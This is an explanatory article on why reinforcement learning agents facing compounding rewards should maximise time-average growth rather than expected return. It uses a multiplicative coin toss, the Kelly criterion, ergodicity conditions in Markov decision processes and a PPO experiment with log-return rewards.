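# Optimizing time-average growth instead of expected return in reinforcement learning

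## Why can a bet with rising expected wealth ruin almost everyone who keeps taking it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the action was. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, and its return is the sum of the rewards it has collected so far. Chance usually plays a part, so the same policy produces different returns on different runs. Standard textbooks therefore define the best policy as the one with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over infinitely many independent runs. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* that an agent in actual use goes through only one of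 those runs, and the average can be a poor guide to it.

Expected return is often a good enough guide to what happens in a single run, but the two can differ greatly when gains and losses compound, meaning that the size of the next reward is proportional to the return already accumulated. Reinvested money compounds, as do populations of rabbits or viruses. Under compounding, the expected return can grow without limit while the return in almost every run shrinks to nothing. Some researchers therefore propose that the agent instead maximize the time-average growth rate, the long-run average change per step in the logarithm of wealth along one run. A coin-tossing game shows how much the two targets can differ.

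### The coin toss

An agent starts with a wealth of 100. In each round, it stakes a fraction F of its current wealth on a fair coin flip. It gains 50% of the stake on heads and loses 40% of it on tails. Wealth corresponds to the return, each round's gain or loss is the reward, and the policy is the choice of F. We start with the riskiest policy, F = 1, where the agent stakes all its wealth every round.

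After one round the agent has 150 or 60. In *The infamous coin toss*, Peters imagines a very large crowd of players who each toss their own coin. Half end the round with 150 and half with 60, so the crowd averages 105. Each round multiplies the average by 1.05, so expected wealth after T rounds is 100 × 1.05^T. This is the ensemble average.

If a single player starts with 100, heads and then tails takes her to 150 and then down to 90. Tails and then heads takes her down to 60 and then up to 90. She loses 10% either way, because the 40% loss applies to a larger sum than the 50% gain. Over two rounds, that is an average factor of √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5%. Heads and tails come up about equally often over a long game, so her wealth shrinks at about this rate.

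Both calculations are correct. Listing every possible path for the first few rounds shows how they fit together.

| Rounds played | Heads | Paths | Wealth on each path | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 225 | 51% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 90 | 41% |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 36 | 8% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 337.50 | 36% |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 135 | 44% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 54 | 17% |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 21.60 | 2% |

The four two-round paths average 110.25, matching the formula, but only one finishes above 100, and it accounts for about half of the total wealth. The eight three-round paths average 115.76, and four of them finish above 100. Three tosses cannot split evenly, so half the paths have at least two heads, which is enough to come out ahead. The share of winning paths therefore does not fall steadily with each round. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani et al., 2023)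 gives a single winning path for three rounds, which is the count for two.

Such luck becomes less likely as the game gets longer. A player needs heads on about 55.7% of her tosses to break even, because one head doesn't make up for the loss from one tail. Over 100 rounds, she needs at least 56 heads, and the chance of that is about 14%. Over 1,000 rounds, she needs at least 558, and the chance falls to roughly one in 7,000. The median player gets exactly 500 heads in 1,000 rounds and ends up with 100 × 0.9^500, or about 1.3 × 10^-21, while expected wealth is about 1.5 × 10^23.

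The mean is some 44 powers of ten above the median, and about half of the expected wealth comes from runs with 714 heads or more. The chance of such a run is less than one in 10^42, so nobody will ever see one. When Baumann and colleagues simulated ten players for 1,000 rounds, all ten finished with almost nothing. When they simulated a hundred players for only 100 rounds, a minority ended above 100.

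"Ruin" in this game is a matter of degree, because a player who loses 40% at a time never reaches exactly zero. In principle she can always recover, but that makes little practical difference once her 100 has shrunk to a billionth of a cent.

This pattern occurs in products of random numbers in general. *Lecture 4* (Young, 2009), a set of notes on rare events, gives an extreme example in which N factors, each 0 or 2 with equal probability, are multiplied together. Of the 2^N possible sequences, all but one give zero and the remaining one gives 2^N, so the mean is 1 for any N. The second example is a stock that doubles in a year with probability 3/8 and otherwise halves, for an expected gain of one sixteenth a year. Over 30 years, the expected value of the holding rises about sixfold, but an investor has only an 11% chance of at least breaking even and a less than 3% chance of matching or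 exceeding that expected value.

### What the law of large numbers applies to

In its simplest form, the law of large numbers applies to independent draws from the same distribution. The amounts won and lost in the coin toss don't meet this condition because they depend on the player's current wealth. A head wins 50 for a player who holds 100 but only 5 for a player who holds 10, so each round's gain depends on the results of all the earlier rounds. People often cite the law to argue that a favourable bet will pay off if taken often enough, but its simplest form doesn't support that argument here.

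The logarithm of wealth meets the condition. Wealth after T rounds is the starting sum multiplied by T random factors, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. At F = 1, each head adds ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 to the logarithm and each tail subtracts 0.511, whether the player is rich or poor. The expected step is the average of these two changes, about −0.053. By the law of large numbers, the average step in a single player's log wealth converges to this value with probability one. Her wealth therefore shrinks toward zero, at a long-run rate of about 5% a round.

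Some players are luckier than others, but the differences grow too slowly to save almost all of them from ruin. The logarithm of wealth has a standard deviation of about 0.46 after one round. Over T independent rounds, that standard deviation grows with the square root of T, while the average decline grows in proportion to T. After 1,000 rounds, the logarithm has fallen by 52.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 14.5. Even a player two standard deviations above the average has only about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of their starting wealth left.

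The ensemble average fixes the number of rounds and lets the number of players grow. However long the game, a large enough group will include the rare big winners who keep the mean high. The time average instead follows one player as the number of rounds grows, and the probability of such exceptional luck falls to zero. With finitely many players and rounds, the result depends on how large the group is relative to the length of the game. *The sum of log-normal variates in geometric Brownian motion* (2018) examines this for a standard model of stock prices, the continuous-time relative of the coin toss. In that model, the number of players must grow roughly as exp(t) for their average to follow the expected value up to time t. For 1,000 rounds of the coin toss, it would take more than 10^42 players. Simulations used to measure the mean have the same problem. Clark University's teaching page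 *Random multiplicative processes* warns that the most probable outcomes will dominate the sample and that the measured average will jump as rare events enter it.

Expected value is a good guide when players share their winnings or when gains do not compound. If a huge crowd pooled its winnings and shared them out after each round, every member would gain about 5% a round. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014; journal publication 2016) applied the same sequence of heads and tails to two games, one in which each toss added or removed a fixed amount and one in which it multiplied wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. With fixed amounts of +50 and −40, a player who starts from 100 and can go into debt along the way can expect to have 5,100 after 1,000 rounds, with a standard deviation of about 1,420. Fewer than one player in a thousand ends with less than she started with. The first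 round offers this player the same bet in both games, so compounding alone explains why nearly everyone loses when the tosses multiply wealth instead.

### How much to stake

The agent need not stake everything. With a bet fraction F, heads multiplies its wealth by 1 + 0.5F and tails by 1 − 0.4F. Expected wealth grows by a factor of 1 + 0.05F a round, which is largest at F = 1, so an agent that maximises expected return should always stake the lot. The time-average growth rate is the expected step in the logarithm:

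g(F) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5F) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4F) = ½ ln(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²)

The logarithm increases with its argument, so it peaks where 1 + 0.1F − 0.2F² does. The slope of this expression, 0.1 − 0.4F, is zero at F = 0.25. This is the Kelly fraction, the share of wealth that makes a single run grow fastest. At this fraction, a win adds 12.5% to the agent's wealth and a loss takes away 10%. A win and a loss together increase wealth by 1.25%, or about 0.62% per round.

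| F | Growth rate per round | Median wealth after 1,000 rounds | Expected wealth after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.40% | 5,400 | 14,700 |
| 0.25 | +0.62% | 49,800 | 2.5 × 10^7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 5.3 × 10^12 |
| 0.75 | −1.9% | 5.0 × 10^-7 | 9.7 × 10^17 |
| 1 | −5.3% | 1.3 × 10^-21 | 1.5 × 10^23 |

(The growth rates are changes in the natural logarithm, which is why the last row shows −5.3% where the factor of 0.949 gives a loss of 5.1%.)

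The last two columns show that raising the stake above F = 0.25 increases expected wealth but lowers the typical player's wealth. At F = 0.5, a win adds 25% and a loss takes 20%, so one win and one loss cancel exactly. Growth is therefore zero, and the logarithm of wealth fluctuates with no upward or downward trend. When F is above 0.5, wealth tends towards zero with probability one, even though every toss has a positive expected gain.

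For small stakes, g(F) is approximately 0.05F − 0.1F². The first term is the expected gain, which rises in proportion to the stake. The second is the growth lost to fluctuations, which rises with the square of the stake, so it is negligible when F is very small but outweighs the gain when F is large enough. This loss does not occur when the bettor stakes a fixed sum each round. F = 0.4 gives exactly the same typical growth as F = 0.1, with swings four times as large.

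The two averages are easy to mix up, even here. Baumann and colleagues (2023) give 1.05 and 1.006 as the growth factors of the expected return under the two policies, but 1.006 is the growth factor of the typical run at the Kelly fraction. Expected wealth at that fraction grows by a factor of 1.0125 a round, as reflected in the table's third column of figures. The conclusion holds either way, and it matters for machine learning because a standard algorithm they trained on this game learned a betting policy that led to ruin in most runs.

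### From Kelly to Peters

The result is much older than its use in reinforcement learning. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, wanted a practical meaning for the rate at which a noisy telephone line transmits information. He imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire before the bookmakers do and bets at even money. The wire is right with probability q. Staking everything each time maximises the gambler's expected capital, which after N bets is (2q)^N times the starting sum. Kelly called this "little comfort", since a wrong message will eventually come and the first one wipes the gambler out.

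Kelly instead had the gambler bet a fixed fraction of his capital, chosen to maximise its growth rate. The best fraction is q − p, the probability that the wire is right minus the probability that it is wrong. If the wire is right 60% of the time, the gambler should stake 20% of his capital on each bet, and his capital then grows by about 2% a bet in the long run. If he staked everything, his expected capital would grow by 20% a bet, but he would have a 0.6% chance of having any left after ten bets. With logarithms taken to base two, the maximum growth rate equals the transmission rate Claude Shannon had defined for the wire.

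Kelly wrote that the logarithm appears because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them, and that this has nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. As a counterexample to his own rule, he described a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week and forbids him to reinvest the winnings. That gambler should maximise expected value. Kelly also conceded that in a game with a known last round, the best stake depends on how the gambler weighs a fortune against being broke. Later critics of growth as a universal goal made this point much more forcefully.

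Kelly had compared his gambler only with others who also stick to fixed fractions. Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, allowed strategies that change with time and with past results. He proved that maximising the expected logarithm of wealth is best in the long run by two standards. As the target sum grows, no other strategy has a shorter expected time to reach it. And any strategy that does not eventually come close to the log-maximising one falls behind it by a factor that grows without limit. Breiman credited Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage with noticing the critical fraction, F = 0.5 in the coin toss, below which a bettor's fortune goes to infinity and above which it goes to zero.

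Peters (2009), in *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity*, separated two growth rates for the same portfolio, one averaged over infinitely many parallel copies and one measured by following a single copy for an infinite time. The two are equal when there is no volatility. With volatility the first is too high, and Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, called it essentially meaningless for a single run. Peters and Gell-Mann then applied the argument to decision theory and found the error in a textbook by Herman Chernoff and Lincoln Moses. The textbook advised readers to repeat any game that is favourable in expectation because their money was bound to increase eventually, which the coin toss shows is false.

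*The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters, 2019) makes the broadest version of the claim. Physicists call a quantity ergodic if its average over time along one run equals its expected value. In the coin toss, neither wealth nor its round-by-round change is ergodic, but the change in the logarithm of wealth is. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that gamblers weigh the logarithm of their money, on the psychological ground that an extra coin is worth less to the rich. Peters keeps the logarithm but attributes it to the way wealth compounds. The arithmetic was in place by 1961, and Peters added a general method, which is to find the function of wealth whose changes are ergodic and maximise the expected value of those changes. On his account, a person facing fixed stakes should maximise expected wealth, and other kinds of growth call for other functions. Economists have contested how much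 of this is new and whether it describes what people ought to want.

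## When do the time average and the expected value of rewards differ?

In the coin toss, the time average and the expected value differ because of compounding. Whether they differ in another task depends on how its rewards arise, which reinforcement learning usually describes with a Markov decision process. In this model, an agent takes an action a in state s and receives the reward given by the reward function r(s, a). A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action. Once a policy fixes how the agent chooses actions, the states form a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before it.

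Write r_t for the reward at step t and R_T for the return after T steps. The two averages are then the expected reward E[r_t] and the time average, which is the limit of R_T/T along one run as T grows. The 2026 tutorial *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* distinguishes two ways in which they can match:

- Rewards are strongly ergodic if E[r_t] equals the time average at every step t, with probability one.
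- Rewards are asymptotically ergodic if E[r_t] approaches the time average as t grows, with probability one.

Suppose a machine earns 1 in every hour it works and nothing while it is broken. A working machine breaks down with probability 0.1 each hour, and a broken one starts working again with probability 0.5. If the machine works at the start, its expected reward is 1 in the first hour, 0.9 in the second and 0.86 in the third, then falls towards 5/6. The long-run time average is also 5/6, so the rewards are asymptotically ergodic. They are not strongly ergodic, because the expected reward is higher in the early hours. They would be strongly ergodic if the machine had a 5/6 chance of working at the start, because its expected reward would then be 5/6 in every hour.

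### Conditions under which they agree

The tutorial's Theorems 4.1 and 4.2 cover cases like this machine. The averages agree if the rewards are bounded and the Markov chain has a single recurrent class of states that is aperiodic. A recurrent class is a group of states that the chain never leaves once it enters, and in which it keeps returning to every state. The class is aperiodic if those returns are not restricted to multiples of some number of steps greater than one, such as two.

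The reason is that a recurrent chain keeps returning to the same state. After every breakdown, the machine's future has the same probabilities, so the stretches between breakdowns are independent draws from one distribution and the law of large numbers applies to them. An average stretch has 2 broken hours and 10 working hours, so the time average is 10/12 = 5/6. The probability that the machine is working at a given hour also converges to 5/6 over time, whatever its initial condition.

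Aperiodicity is needed only for the expected reward at a given step to converge. If a chain alternates between rewards of 1 and 0, every run averages ½, but the expected reward switches between 0 and 1 from step to step. The bounded-reward condition can be relaxed. *Sample-path optimality and variance-minimization of average cost Markov control processes* (1999) allows unbounded costs and shows that, under suitable hypotheses, a fixed policy is optimal for the average cost along single runs exactly when it is optimal for the expected average cost.

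Much of the existing theory assumes a single recurrent class. Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, call a decision process unichain if every deterministic policy produces one recurrent class, possibly with transient states that the chain eventually leaves for good. The long-run average reward is then the same from every starting state. A multichain process can have several recurrent classes. Lee and Ryu report that earlier convergence results for average-reward policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy by small adjustments, covered only unichain processes. In a unichain process with bounded rewards, a single long run gives the same average reward as averaging over many runs.

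### What breaks the agreement

In the coin toss, the reward depends on the return so far. At F = 1, the expected reward in round t is 5 × 1.05^(t−1), which grows without limit, while the time average of the rewards is 0. Making wealth part of the state would restore the standard form, but the conditions would still fail because rewards would be unbounded and wealth would drift towards zero without settling into a lasting distribution.

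The time average and the expected value can also differ outside finance. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a plant population that grows by 30% in a good year and shrinks by 25% in a bad one, with both equally likely. Its expected size rises by 2.5% a year, but a typical population shrinks by about 1.3% a year and eventually dies out.

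Even without compounding, the time average can differ from the expected value if the reward wanders over time. Suppose a walker starts at 0 and moves one step left or right with equal probability, and the reward is her current position. Her expected position is always 0, but she can spend long periods on one side of it. Her average position over 10,000 steps has a standard deviation of about 58, which grows as the walk gets longer.

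If a process has separate recurrent classes, the time average and the expected value can differ even when rewards are bounded and their distribution doesn't change over time. Suppose someone picks either a fair coin or a two-headed coin at random, then tosses that coin forever and earns 1 for each head. The expected reward is 0.75 on every toss, but the time average is 0.5 if they picked the fair coin and 1 if they picked the two-headed one.

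Irreversible decisions create such classes in practice. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) gives the example of an agent that goes down a steep slope and cannot climb back up. In a communicating process, where some policy leads from any state to any other, the agent can always undo a mistake. Yu and Heidt argue that essentially any real system with irreversible decisions is multichain. If so, this kind of failure is probably more common in robotics than the compounding kind.

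An absorbing state, such as a robot's destruction, is a recurrent class of its own. It can make the time average differ from the expected value if some runs end there and others don't. If a robot earns 1 per step while intact and has a 1% chance of destruction at every step, its expected reward per step and its time average both go to 0. If it instead faces a single dangerous crossing with a 70% chance of survival and is safe afterwards, its expected reward per step settles at 0.7, while its time average is 1 in runs where it survives and 0 in the others.

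An environment's complexity is a poor guide to whether its rewards are ergodic. Baumann and colleagues, in their earlier paper on non-ergodic reward increments, argue that since even the standard model of stock prices, a simple linear process, is non-ergodic, nobody can assume ergodicity in the complicated nonlinear environments where reinforcement learning is most useful. The caution is fair, but stock prices in that model are non-ergodic because they compound and drift. An environment with a million states and messy dynamics can still have bounded rewards and one aperiodic recurrent class.

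### Ergodic rewards and ergodic decision processes

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually use "ergodic" to describe the decision process. An ergodic process settles into a stable distribution over states that doesn't depend on its starting state. Ergodicity of the rewards is a separate property, and Baumann and colleagues give two examples meant to show that either can occur without the other.

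The first example is an agent that stays in its initial state forever and receives a reward of 1 at every step. The process is not ergodic, because its state always depends on where it started, but the expected reward and the time average are both 1. The example correctly shows that the two can be equal even when a process is not ergodic.

The other is a process with two states, in which the agent has a 50% chance of switching at every step. It receives +1 in one state and −1 in the other, so its return is a fair random walk. By the law of large numbers, the time average of the rewards converges with probability one to the expected reward, which is 0. Baumann and colleagues wrongly conclude that the two differ, because the variance of the return R_T is unbounded as T grows. That variance is about T, but the time average is R_T/T, whose variance is about 1/T. After a million steps, the return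 is typically about 1,000 away from zero, so the average reward is only about 0.001 away. Theorem 4.1 of the later tutorial also implies that the time average equals the expected reward here, since the rewards are bounded and the two states form a single aperiodic class.

The confusion likely comes from not distinguishing a random walk from its steps. Peters and Gell-Mann showed that when a gamble adds or removes fixed amounts, wealth is non-ergodic but the changes in wealth are ergodic. In the two-state example, the return corresponds to wealth and the rewards correspond to the changes.

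Rewards can be non-ergodic in an ergodic process only if they depend on something outside the state. The coin toss is an example if we describe it as having a single state, the gaming table. A chain with one state is trivially ergodic, but the rewards are not, because they depend on the player's wealth. This description stretches the definition of a Markov decision process, in which the reward depends only on the state and action. Under the strict definition, if rewards are bounded and the chain is aperiodic with one recurrent class, the rewards are always asymptotically ergodic.

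### Average-reward reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning already has a branch devoted to long-run performance. Average-reward methods go back to work on dynamic programming by Ronald Howard in 1960 and David Blackwell in 1962. They look for the policy π with the highest gain, which Yu and Heidt define for a starting state s as

g_π(s) = lim (1/N) E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_(N−1)], as N → ∞.

The gain closely resembles the time average, but it takes the expectation over all runs before taking the long-term limit.

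In a finite process with bounded rewards, the gain equals the expected value of the time average. If there is only one recurrent class, every run has that same time average. With several classes, the time average can differ greatly between runs, which the gain does not show. Suppose one road leads with equal probability to a region that gives a reward of 3 per step or to one that gives none, and another road leads to a region that gives 1 per step. An average-reward agent takes the first road because its gain is 1.5, but it has a 50% chance of receiving no reward in the region it reaches. Switching to the time average does not settle which road is better, because the first road's time average is random. Someone still has to decide how to weigh a 50% chance of 3 against a certain 1.

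The same distinction matters for safety limits. The more common constraint requires the expected average cost to stay below a limit. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* compares this with requiring the time-average cost itself to stay below the limit with probability one. The two constraints are equivalent for certain classes of decision process but lead to different policies in many nontrivial problems. If the 3 and 0 above were costs and the limit were 2, the first road would meet the limit in expectation but exceed it in half of all runs.

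When rewards are unbounded, taking the expectation before the limit can give a very different result from taking the limit first. In the coin toss, the average expected reward over T rounds is roughly the expected wealth divided by T, so it is largest at F = 1 for any finite T. As T grows, it goes to infinity for every F above 0, so the gain does not distinguish cautious bets from ruinous ones. Baier and colleagues found the same effect in a chain that multiplies a quantity by 2 or 1/3 with equal probability. The expected product after n draws is (7/6)^n, which goes to infinity, but the product goes to 0 along almost every path, so the expectation of its limit is 0.

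### Why the objective has to be a growth rate

In the coin toss, maximising the time average of the rewards in a single run instead of their expected value avoids some bad choices, but this criterion is too coarse to find the best stake. The table compares it with the other two criteria, counting the starting wealth of 100 as part of the return.

| Bet fraction F | Gain (expectation first) | Time average of reward in one run | Time-average growth rate |
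|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | Infinite | Infinite | Positive, highest at 0.25 |
| 0.5 | Infinite | No limit | 0 |
| Above 0.5, up to 1 | Infinite | 0 | Negative |

The time average of the rewards is essentially wealth divided by the number of rounds. At F = 1, wealth shrinks to nothing, so the ratio goes to 0. At F = 0, wealth stays at 100, so the ratio also goes to 0, and ruin scores the same as not playing. For any F strictly between 0 and 0.5, wealth grows exponentially along almost every run while the number of rounds grows only linearly, so the ratio goes to infinity whether the player stakes 1% or the Kelly fraction.

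When F = 0.5, the logarithm of wealth is a fair random walk. Baier and colleagues point out that such a walk almost surely reaches arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values. Its swings are large enough that wealth divided by time also comes arbitrarily close to zero and exceeds every bound, and therefore never converges.

When wealth compounds, the raw gain per round has no stable size. Peters, in *What's a growth rate, really?*, proposes that a proper growth rate should have the same value whenever one measures it. This rate is the change per unit of time in x if a quantity x grows linearly, in ln x if it grows exponentially, and in √x if it grows as the square of time. When growth is random, the rate varies from step to step, so Peters requires it to be ergodic instead of constant.

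The change in log wealth meets this requirement in the coin toss. For a fixed F, the changes are independent draws from one distribution, so they are strongly ergodic, and their average ranks policies that tie under the raw time average. Some policies still tie, such as F = 0 and F = 0.5, which both have a growth rate of zero even though wealth stays fixed under the first and can swing without limit under the second.

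A growth rate is also useful only if the process keeps going. Baier and colleagues describe a choice between two options that soon end. One multiplies the agent's holding by 4 and stops. The other doubles it and then, with probability 2/5 each time, doubles it again until it stops. The long-run growth rate is zero for both because nothing changes after the end, so the time average gives no reason to prefer either. The repeated doubling has the higher expected result, 6 times the original holding against 4, while the certain fourfold gain has the higher expected logarithm.

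## How does a change of reward make an ordinary agent maximise growth?

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms maximise the expected sum of whatever rewards they receive. A designer who wants growth can therefore keep the algorithm and change the reward. In the coin toss, the change in log wealth is a suitable reward, because its expected value equals the growth rate of a single run. Other kinds of growth require other functions of wealth, which the designer can derive with a short calculation if they know how wealth evolves.

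### Deriving the function from the dynamics

*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2026) starts with a person who must choose between two random wealth processes and wants the one that will leave her richer with a probability that approaches one as time passes. As in the coin toss, the raw gain per unit of time cannot rank two processes that both grow exponentially, so Peters and Adamou apply a function u to wealth. Because u is increasing, it never changes which process is ahead. If u is chosen well, the transformed wealth has a finite average rate of change that is the same along one run as across many. They call such a function an ergodicity transformation.

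It is enough for the changes in u to be independent and to have the same distribution in every period, like the changes in log wealth in the coin toss. If wealth also moves without jumps, u must follow Brownian motion with drift, which is a steady trend α plus random noise of constant strength β.

Suppose that wealth x follows

dx = a(x) dt + b(x) dW,

where the drift a(x) is the average change per unit of time at wealth x, b(x) is the size of the noise, and dW is a small normally distributed shock. Itô's lemma, the chain rule for random processes, gives the change in u:

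du = [a(x)u′(x) + ½b(x)²u″(x)] dt + b(x)u′(x) dW.

The term with u″ appears because a curved function responds differently to upward and downward shocks of the same size. For u to be a Brownian motion with drift, both coefficients must be constant. Setting the second one equal to β gives

u′(x) = β/b(x).

The slope of u must therefore be inversely proportional to the noise. If wealth fluctuates ten times as much at one level as at another, u must be ten times flatter at the first level so that the fluctuations in u are the same size at both.

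The noise alone thus determines u, apart from its scale and starting point. The first coefficient must then equal α, which restricts the drift. Since u″ = −βb′/b², the requirement becomes aβ/b − ½βb′ = α, or

a(x) = b(x)[α/β + ½b′(x)].

If the drift has any other form, no function of wealth turns the process into Brownian motion with drift. Three cases that satisfy the condition are:

| Noise b(x) | Required drift a(x) | Function u(x) |
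|---|---|---|
| β | α | x |
| βx | (α + ½β²)x | ln x |
| 2β√x | 2α√x + β² | √x |

With constant noise, u equals wealth, so the ordinary reward needs no change. Constant noise is the continuous version of betting a fixed sum each round.

When noise is proportional to wealth, the transformation is the logarithm. The standard model of stock prices, with drift μx and noise σx, always satisfies the condition, and its growth rate is α = μ − ½σ². The coin toss has nearly the same formula for small stakes, because fluctuations reduce its growth rate by 0.1F², which is about half the variance of each round's gain.

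The square root lies between these two. If √x rises from 10 to 11, wealth rises from 100 to 121, a gain of 21. If √x rises from 100 to 101, wealth rises from 10,000 to 10,201, a gain of 201. When wealth is a hundred times larger, the same step in √x therefore changes it by about ten times as much. Gabriel Cramer proposed the square root as a measure of the value of money in a letter of 1728, ten years before Bernoulli published his logarithm.

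In the square-root case, the model needs an extra rule for what happens when wealth reaches zero, because Brownian motion can fall below any level but √x cannot be negative. The logarithm avoids this problem because it maps the positive numbers onto the whole number line.

The drift condition is stricter than a long-run comparison needs. Suppose an investor holds shares that follow the stock-price model and adds a fixed wage w each year. The logarithm is still needed to make the noise constant, but the drift of log wealth is now μ − ½σ² + w/x, which is higher when her wealth x is low, so no function of wealth makes both the noise and the drift constant. But if the shares grow in the long run, w/x approaches zero as she gets richer, and the average change in log wealth converges to μ − ½σ².

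Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because the agent's policy helps determine the dynamics. In the coin toss, betting any fixed fraction F of wealth makes the noise proportional to wealth, so the logarithm suits all of these policies. But an agent that staked 10 coins every round would face constant noise, for which the right function is linear. Growth rates in coins per round and in log units cannot be compared, so the designer has to pick a single function for every policy. With the logarithm, a fixed stake ranks below any fraction that makes wealth grow exponentially, which is correct in the long run, but all profitable fixed stakes have the same long-run growth rate of zero.

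### When the payment date is uncertain

For some gambles, no function of wealth equates the two averages. *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (Berman and Kirstein, 2021) studies gambles that pay a certain amount on an uncertain date. Suppose a lottery pays 100 after either one week or nine weeks, with equal probability, and a new round starts after each payment. A round's growth rate is 100 a week if the payment comes early and about 11 a week if it comes late, so the expected rate is about 56 a week. Over many rounds, the player receives 100 every five weeks on average, or 20 a week.

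Wealth changes by fixed amounts here, so the usual method would choose the linear function for u, but the two averages still differ. To make them equal, u would have to scale each payment by 0.36, or by 0.96 if the possible delays were four and six weeks. So u would need to depend on the delays as well as on wealth.

The mismatch arises because the expected rate weights every round equally, however long it lasts. In this example, giving the agent its reward week by week, with zero in weeks without a payment, removes the mismatch: the expected reward per week approaches 20, which equals the time average. Designers should therefore check how the task counts time before looking for a transformation of money.

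### The logarithm as a reward

The log-return reward is the change in the logarithm of wealth from one round to the next, ln R_t − ln R_(t−1), where R_t is the return after round t, including the starting sum. Over T rounds, the intermediate terms in the sum of these rewards cancel, leaving ln R_T − ln R_0. An algorithm that maximises the expected sum of rewards therefore maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth, without any change to its code.

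In the coin toss, each reward depends only on the current stake and the toss. The bet in one round does not affect the rewards available in the next, so the agent can treat each round as a separate one-step choice. The best stake is F = 0.25 regardless of the agent's wealth or the number of rounds left. Discounting later rewards, as most algorithms do, does not change the best stake because it only changes how much each round counts.

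To produce growth, rewards must be ergodic and must also add up to an increasing function of final wealth, as log returns do. Percentage gains meet only the first condition. They do not depend on wealth, and with a fixed F they are independent draws from one distribution, so they are ergodic. But a gain of 50% followed by a loss of 40% adds up to +10%, while wealth falls by 10%. The expected percentage gain is 0.05F, so an agent that maximised it would stake everything and go broke.

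Maximising the expected log return one period at a time works only when decisions don't affect later opportunities. An investor who pays no trading fees and is too small to move prices can use this method, even if the odds change from week to week. With fees, the cost of tomorrow's trades depends on today's holdings, so the agent has to plan ahead. It can still use a standard algorithm, because the total reward is still the sum of the rewards from each period.

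*KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent bets on matches over a season, uses the log-return reward. After each matchday, the agent receives the change in the logarithm of its bankroll. Over the season, these rewards add up to the logarithm of the ratio of final to initial bankroll. Scoring requires only the match results and the bookmakers' odds.

The logarithm is defined only for positive numbers. This causes no problem in the coin toss, because even an agent that stakes everything keeps 60% after a tail. If an agent can lose everything on a bet, the worst reward is minus infinity, and near-total losses give very large negative rewards that can disrupt training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training method that starts from expected log wealth and compares the log return of each run with the average of its group. This difference has no lower limit, so the method adds a parameter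 that bounds it without changing the order of the runs. The bound makes training easier to control, but the method no longer maximises expected log wealth exactly.

Many tasks have returns that start at zero or go negative, such as a robot that loses a point for every second it takes. A designer could add a constant to the return before taking the logarithm, but this changes the objective. If the coin-toss agent has 100 and the designer adds 100 inside the logarithm, the best bet for a single round rises from F = 0.25 to F = 0.5, the stake at which long-run growth is zero. If the agent's wealth falls to about 33, the best single-round bet is to stake everything.

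### Training an agent on the coin toss

Baumann and colleagues tested the log-return reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy while keeping each change small. They kept the default settings of a public implementation and trained one agent on the raw gains and losses and another on log returns. Training lasted 100,000 episodes. They then ran each policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds, with a starting wealth of 100. The table compares the results with the theoretical values for the Kelly fraction.

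| Policy | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, raw reward | 0.00025 | 115 |
| PPO, log-return reward | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Kelly fraction, theory | 49,800 | 2.5 × 10^7 |

The typical agent trained on raw rewards lost almost all its wealth, while the typical agent trained on log returns multiplied its wealth by 56. Baumann and colleagues report that the figures vary between training runs but that the log-return reward consistently gives better results.

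The log-return agent still fell well short of the best policy. Its median final wealth was 5,645, about a ninth of the Kelly median. A constant stake of either F = 0.10 or F = 0.40 would give a median close to that. The mean fits F = 0.10 better, because that stake implies an expected wealth of about 15,000, whereas F = 0.40 would almost certainly have produced enormous wealth in some of the 100 runs. The agent therefore probably learned to stake about a tenth of its wealth, less than half the Kelly fraction.

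Some agents trained on log returns stopped betting altogether. Baumann and colleagues describe these agents as trapped in a local optimum at F = 0, but the growth rate rises as soon as F exceeds zero and has only one peak, at F = 0.25. The trap must therefore come from the training procedure. Learning is slow here because moving from F = 0.10 to F = 0.25 improves the expected reward by only about 0.002 a round, while luck makes the reward at the Kelly fraction vary by about 0.11 in either direction.

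The raw-reward agent is harder to interpret. Its median matches that of a constant stake of about 0.69, which is below the F = 1 that would maximise expected wealth but well above the 0.5 at which growth turns negative. Baumann and colleagues ran this policy a million times and obtained a mean of 48,010. A constant stake of 0.69 would have given a higher mean, because about 360 of the million runs would each have finished with more than 48 billion, and any one of them would have pushed the mean above 48,010. The agent must have varied its stake during a run, perhaps by betting less when it was rich.

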